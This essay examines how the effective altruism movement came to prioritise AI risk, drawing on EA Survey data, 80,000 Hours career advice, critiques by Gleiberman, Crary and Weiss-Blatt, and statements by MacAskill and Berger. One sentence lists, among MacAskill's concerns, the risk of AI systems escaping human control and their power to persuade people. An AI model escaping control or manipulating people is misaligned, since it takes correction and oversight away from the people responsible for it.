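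Members' enthusiasm for longtermism itself did not grow in the same way. Agreement with it fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a separate survey that found effective altruists rather lukewarm about it.

### Why the most involved members favour AI

The averages don't show the large difference between members who consider themselves highly engaged in EA and those who don't. Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at a 2024 meeting of EA leaders a similar question, and their answers leaned further towards the long term than those of either group.

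| Share of resources, 2024 | Long-term causes | Near-term human causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less engaged respondents | 29.7% | 45.8% |
| Highly engaged respondents | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| 25 leaders | 45.2% | 22.6% |

This helps explain why outsiders and ordinary members can describe the movement so differently. A journalist who interviews its leaders and goes to its conferences will mostly meet people from the table's lower rows. But even the leaders gave AI only about the same share as leaders had in 2019, while global health's share rose from about 11% to 16%. The organisers had chosen the guests with branding and funding in mind, so the rise may only reflect who was invited.

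Moss and Schmiess found the same link between engagement and long-term causes in an earlier EA Survey. People may join to fight poverty, hear the arguments for long-term causes and change their minds. Or the movement may now attract people who already care about AI, who then become its most active members. It's also possible that people who disagree with the emphasis on AI drift away.

Surveys that question a new sample each time can't show whether members changed their minds or the membership changed. Suppose a group has 100 members, 60 who favour global health and 40 who favour AI. The group becomes evenly split if ten people switch to AI, if 20 AI supporters join, or if 20 global health supporters leave. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including those who quit. Rethink Priorities had this problem in 2019, when climate change narrowly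 overtook AI risk and the organisation could not tell whether members had changed their minds or the sample had changed.

Some members were certainly persuaded, because so many reported changing cause. But they were recalling their past views, and people who had already left weren't there to answer. The movement probably also attracted people who were already inclined to prioritise AI. In the 2024 survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else, and 80,000 Hours had put AI first for eight years.

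It is hard to tell how far 80,000 Hours' coaching changed people's priorities and how far it selected people who already held them. In 2019, people who had received coaching were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, after Rethink Priorities controlled for other differences. The coaches may have persuaded them. But 80,000 Hours chose people to coach partly by how likely they were to enter its priority careers, and in 2017 it was recruiting candidates at the end of its article on AI risk, so many of them must have been interested in AI before their first call.

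Departures could bias the EA Survey in either direction. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. If they no longer answer the survey, it understates how many members moved to AI. But it overstates how many of the original members were persuaded if people who cared about poverty left in frustration.

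Respondents also rate their own engagement. Someone with an ordinary job who gives 10% of their salary for bednets may feel less engaged than an employee of an AI safety organisation, although both follow the movement's advice. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which causes the movement offers jobs in rather than how committed people are.

### Working for the companies that build AI

Some of the careers 80,000 Hours promoted were at companies trying to build AGI. In its 2016 review, the organization counted a reader's job at "a top AGI company" among its successes. In 2018 it ranked career changes by impact, and its examples for the second-highest category included becoming an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI. It had originally defined that category as doing, very roughly, as much good as a donation of $1 million to $10 million.

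In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and are too willing to see AI take over the future from people. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. This closeness is a concern because good researchers make a company more capable, and their reputation for caring about safety can make it look more trustworthy. Many also own shares, so they gain money if the company grows and lose it if someone stops the company. When they donate that wealth to groups that scrutinise AI companies, those groups come to depend on the industry too.

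80,000 Hours argues that a job at a leading AI company can be the best step for some people, even outside the safety teams. The argument is that these companies will probably build advanced AI anyway, that safety researchers need access to the newest models, and that employees who worry about the risks may influence decisions that outsiders only hear about later. But 80,000 Hours accepts that people in such jobs could do a lot of accidental harm. In 2024, after damaging news about OpenAI, the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board lost confidence in the company's commitment to safety and limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

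The disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise. If a cautious researcher takes a job that a careless one would have filled, the company is probably a little safer and not much faster. If the company could not have found anyone as good, the researcher has also helped it build AI sooner. That was more likely in the early years, when few people had the skills, so the objection applies more strongly to founders and early employees than to one more safety researcher at a large company today. 80,000 Hours' ratings can't resolve this disagreement, because it relied partly on guesses from researchers and donors to rate the most valuable career changes. The scale allows negative scores for harmful changes, but whether joining OpenAI in 2018 deserves one depends largely on how the technology turns out.

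## Did the movement drift, or was AI risk there from the start?

People who object to effective altruists working for AI companies often assume that the movement once had a better purpose and lost it. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* tells that story from the point of view of someone who admired the early movement. It credits early effective altruists with a "powerful humanist ethos". They sent money wherever it would do the most good, which almost always meant very poor countries, and they expected charities to prove that their programmes worked. GiveWell had 37 full-time researchers and recommended only four top charities. Then many effective altruists took up causes where such proof is hardly ever possible.

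The essay's best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he defended "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for a few enormous successes. Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Karnofsky admitted that close relationships among effective altruists working on the same cause greatly raised the risk of losing objectivity, but he thought the risk was worth accepting. A donor who had joined because GiveWell demanded strong evidence could reasonably feel that the standard had changed.

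But GiveWell began looking for unproven, high-risk projects in September 2011, a few months before the movement chose its name. Quillette also concedes that the shift follows from the movement's utilitarian premises. If so, effective altruists followed their founding ideas to a conclusion that some admirers dislike, which isn't quite the same as drifting from those ideas.

The philosopher Alice Crary also sees a "dramatic shift" away from present suffering, but in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* she argues that EA and longtermism make the same mistake. Both assume that a detached observer can measure wellbeing and add it up across countries, species and centuries. Crary thinks this method hides injustice, because nobody can understand racist violence, for example, without knowing its history and the institutions that sustain it. In her view, effective altruists were already neglecting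 the political causes of poverty when they were buying bednets.

Peter Singer, whose essay inspired the movement, disagrees with both Crary and the longtermists. Crary reports Singer's argument that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future if this is a pivotal moment in history, and will have been worth doing even if it isn't. Singer would therefore restore the emphasis on poverty, but Crary thinks the problem would remain.

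### What early leaders wrote about existential risk

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that the AI agenda was "hidden in plain sight" from the beginning. She says leaders talked to the public about poverty while the core of the movement pursued the ideas of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom is the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. Gleiberman traces their agenda to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

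Gleiberman spent four years reading the online EA community without taking part. She collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including forum posts, course syllabuses, tax forms and deleted web pages recovered from archives. About a quarter came from three sites: the EA Forum, LessWrong, where many people interested in AI risk met, and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum that closed in 2014. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with an outsider than with each other.

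Her clearest example is Nick Beckstead. In 2010 he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers University, and in media appearances that year and the next he presented himself as focused on ending global poverty. In 2011 his essay "Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk" won a contest run by Bostrom's institute. Longtermists now treat his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, as a founding text. Toby Ord's interest goes back further. He was writing with Bostrom by 2004 and was working at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he came up with Giving What We Can, whose first logo Bostrom helped design.

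According to Gleiberman, the movement's vocabulary let both projects run under one name. Newcomers took "impartiality" to mean that a child in Africa matters as much as a child next door, while committed members also took it to mean that someone born in a million years matters as much as someone alive today. A speaker could use the word with both audiences without saying anything false.

These documents show that several leaders took existential risk seriously before EA had a name. They don't show how many members agreed, because Gleiberman deliberately prioritized leaders, core members and posts about how to present the movement. The available estimates suggest that only a minority did. A leader of Giving What We Can guessed in 2011 that 10–15% of its general membership was heavily interested in existential risk. In 2012 MacAskill reported that 34% of surveyed 80,000 Hours members intended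 to give to that cause.

Many people who built the movement put poverty first. In 2011 the Giving What We Can pledge committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries, and nearly all tracked EA money in 2012 went to global health. Karnofsky has since come to believe that AI may make this the most important century in history. He says this is "very far from where I expected to end up" when he set out to do good.

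MacAskill's history is harder to classify. While promoting *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, he wrote that trying to help unknown future people had "initially left me cold". Yet in November 2012 he had written on LessWrong that, for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk matters far more than reducing poverty. Both statements can be true, since people often see where an argument leads long before they accept it. But he clearly knew the argument, and how much it mattered for choosing between causes, in the year he helped launch the Centre for Effective Altruism.

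### Was it a bait-and-switch?

In Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt uses Gleiberman's work to make a stronger accusation. She calls EA a "Trojan horse" and says its founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Gleiberman describes the two versions of EA as a "deliberate strategy", but she says she has no doubt that everyone working under its name sincerely believes they are doing good. Weiss-Blatt's charge requires evidence that the founders intended to deceive people, and Beckstead's career isn't such evidence, because someone can campaign against poverty and also write a thesis about extinction.

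The most damaging document is a 2011 exchange on the Felicifia forum. A high-school student remarked that the group about to become 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, posting as Utilitymonster, replied that this was exactly right, and that the group should talk publicly about lives saved, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity came up. Gleiberman knows of other posts that confirm the writer's role but does not name the person.

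Other influential people gave similar advice. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of EA only for its visibility and for bringing people to "the actual plot". In 2015 he said that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

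So some influential people did want to lead with poverty because it was more appealing, but that is far from showing that the founders invented the poverty work as a disguise. Yudkowsky did not found Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he was giving his own view of what mattered. Weiss-Blatt also weakens her case by quoting MacAskill's 2012 remark about poverty in her conclusion without the "if" that had introduced it.

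The advice was also public, and Gleiberman found it years later with a search engine and web archives. Singer's 2015 book on EA, *The Most Good You Can Do*, has a final chapter on existential risk and the case for safe AI, though he treats these as philosophers' discussions that readers needn't follow. This makes a secret plan less plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because someone who had just read a popular book about bednets had no reason to search an obscure utilitarian forum for the leaders' real views.

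Donors to the Against Malaria Foundation got the bednets they paid for. People who joined for one cause and were steered towards another had the most reason to complain. Sam Hilton, a community organiser, felt that his 80,000 Hours coach had a "hidden agenda" to push him into AI. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, learned at an Oxford conference that the core members mostly favoured focusing on the far future. He agreed with them, but said the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Another member took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped". By 2019 a guide for EA groups had warned organisers about this problem and advised them to mention a wide range of causes.

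The emphasis on poverty probably misled some recruits, especially between 2013 and 2016, and some influential members wanted it that way. The evidence that the founders planned to deceive people is weak. Their private emails from 2009 to 2012 and records of their own donations would be better evidence. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan complained, without naming anyone, that some people who wrote introductions full of poverty examples gave only to MIRI.

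### Did members get a fair choice between causes?

Many effective altruists think the change can be explained without drift or deception. A cause-neutral movement should change its priorities when its members' beliefs change, and the ambiguity Gleiberman found may simply come with a goal as broad as doing the most good.

This explains how the shift could have been legitimate. Whether it was depends partly on how fairly the movement presented the alternatives, and critics had specific complaints about that. One reader counted the pages of the *EA Handbook*'s second edition and found that AI took up 45.7% of the sections on causes. More than half of the articles on global poverty and animals explained why readers might *not* choose those causes. From late 2017 to early 2021, the movement's main introductory website featured at least three articles on AI or the long-term future and none on global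 poverty. In the only round of the EA Grants programme with published data, long-term projects received about 16 times as much money as poverty and animal projects combined.

These complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders were still hiding the movement's interest in AI risk. Earlier recruits had objected that introductions to EA barely covered the subject, but members were now objecting to too much coverage. Gleiberman's account therefore fits the years up to about 2016 better than the years after.

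Max Dalton, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism when critics collected these examples in 2022, accepted much of the criticism. He apologised and said he had personally caused several of the mistakes, but he defended some of the decisions. He thought the grants programme had funded good projects but should have used another name, because anything called "EA" ought to represent the whole movement. The organisation had since rewritten the handbook and changed how it evaluated grants.

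Dalton wanted the material to reflect the views of people who had thought carefully about choosing causes, rather than give every cause equal space. He guessed that 70–80% of expert opinion favoured long-term or existential-risk work. A strongly longtermist member objected that this would select the wrong experts, because people who spend a year comparing causes tend to be those who find the question difficult and are drawn to unusual answers. Someone who heard about EA in 2013 and immediately started working on poverty would be less likely to be in the sample. The member pointed out that philosophers of religion believe in God more often than other philosophers do, and that few people treat this as good evidence that God exists.

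That objection seems right, and it also affects how to interpret the conversions. A neutral organisation can recommend work on AI risk if it thinks the case is strong, just as GiveWell recommends some charities over others. But if a reader changes their mind after reading a one-sided handbook, that is little independent evidence that AI deserved the space. "Update" is a fair description of Karnofsky's change of mind, which took years. It fits Ord less well, because he was interested in existential risk before he started Giving What We Can.

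### Turning to AI without turning to longtermism

Some effective altruists may have turned to AI to protect people already alive, without becoming much more interested in distant generations. The EA Survey gives this explanation some support. Between 2022 and 2024, respondents gave AI risk higher priority but agreed slightly less, by about 0.1 on a five-point scale, that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average response to that statement was roughly neutral, with opinion split into two camps.

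Alexander Berger, who spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and wellbeing, changed his mind about AI risk. He writes in his March 2026 letter that he was "initially skeptical" that it was as important, or as easy to reduce, as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. He now thinks people who predicted that AGI would arrive early have been much more accurate than he was, though he notes that extrapolating from recent trends is also how bubbles form.

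Berger also gives a practical reason for funding more safety research. Researchers used to lack useful approaches, but better AI models have made safety experiments easier, so the main shortages are now money and talent. Coefficient's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. None of this reasoning depends on how many people might live in the next million years. But Coefficient began funding the field in 2015, when Berger was still a sceptic, so his change of mind helps explain the funding's recent growth but not its origin.

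The same survey contains evidence against this explanation. Respondents who agreed more strongly with the statement about the long-term future gave AI risk a higher priority, and the link was stronger for AI than for other existential risks. People who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as large a share of resources to "longtermist" causes. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey included global catastrophic risks in that category. Someone who cared only about living people but feared an AI disaster in 2030 would probably have put money there too.

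The link with longtermism is real, but it is compatible with the falling average. Suppose most early AI supporters were longtermists and many newer ones are simply alarmed by recent progress. Longtermists would still be more likely than other members to prioritise AI, even as the cause spread beyond them. If so, the link should weaken in future surveys. Researchers could also ask AI supporters whether they would choose the same cause if only people now alive counted.

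The two groups may want different AI policies. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. But around 600 million people would die during the delay, and if safe AI could have saved a fifth of them, 120 million would die because of the delay. Someone who counts only living people should then oppose the delay, while someone who also counts 100 billion future people should support it. In 2022, MacAskill similarly worried that people who learned about AI without accepting longtermism might decide that the benefits to themselves outweighed the risk, and try to speed up its development.

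### MacAskill's "third way"

MacAskill has moved further towards AI since then. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) writes that some people think EA will fade away now that AI safety has become a movement of its own, while others want it to return to causes such as global health and animal welfare. He proposes a "third way", in which effective altruists make the transition to a world with AGI a major focus, though "far from the only focus".

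MacAskill's concerns about AI include the welfare of AI systems, their character and their power to persuade people, as well as the risk of AI escaping human control. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he agrees with calling EA "principles-first" but worries that the label can become cover for promoting "the classic mix of cause areas". Critics of the handbook had complained that a supposedly neutral movement was promoting AI as a cause. MacAskill fears that appeals to neutrality could now protect older causes from a fair comparison with newer ones.

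His own research follows this plan. He is a senior research fellow at Forethought, which studies how to handle the transition to very advanced AI. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists six articles from February to June 2026, and four have AI or AGI in the title. One argues that the character of AI systems is important, and another sets out projects to prepare for AGI. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that effective altruists are well suited to the neglected problems around superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because they are sensitive to scale and willing to consider strange ideas.

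But MacAskill doesn't seem to have abandoned longtermism. The other two articles are about population ethics and about what would make the future good. He is interested in AI character partly because he is interested in what kind of society will exist after AGI, which matters much more if that society might last a very long time. So the idea of a turn to AI without longtermism fits Berger better than it fits MacAskill.

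*Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) suggests that AI safety is also growing away from EA. Olvera writes that AI safety "started with the same math" but now has its own training programmes. Many recruits join because they care about AI, and have no particular attachment to EA. Counting all of them as effective altruists would exaggerate how far the original movement changed.

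### What would tell these explanations apart?

Most of these explanations can be true of different people. Ord and Beckstead were interested in existential risk from early on, Karnofsky and Berger changed their minds, and some newcomers never cared much about bednets. The same change can be described as drift or updating, because someone who thinks the arguments for prioritizing AI risk are bad will call it drift when other people accept them. That disagreement is about whether the arguments work, so more historical documents won't settle it.

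The charge that the founders deceived people conflicts with the claim that they were sincerely trying to help the poor. The charge would look much weaker if their records showed that they gave their own money to malaria charities in the years when they publicly recommended those charities, and stronger if they gave only to existential risk causes.

The best test of cause neutrality may be whether effective altruists will move back to the older causes when they have reason to. A long plateau in AI progress would be one reason. Another would be a large increase in AI safety funding from Anthropic's shareholders, because the next dollar might then do more good in global health.
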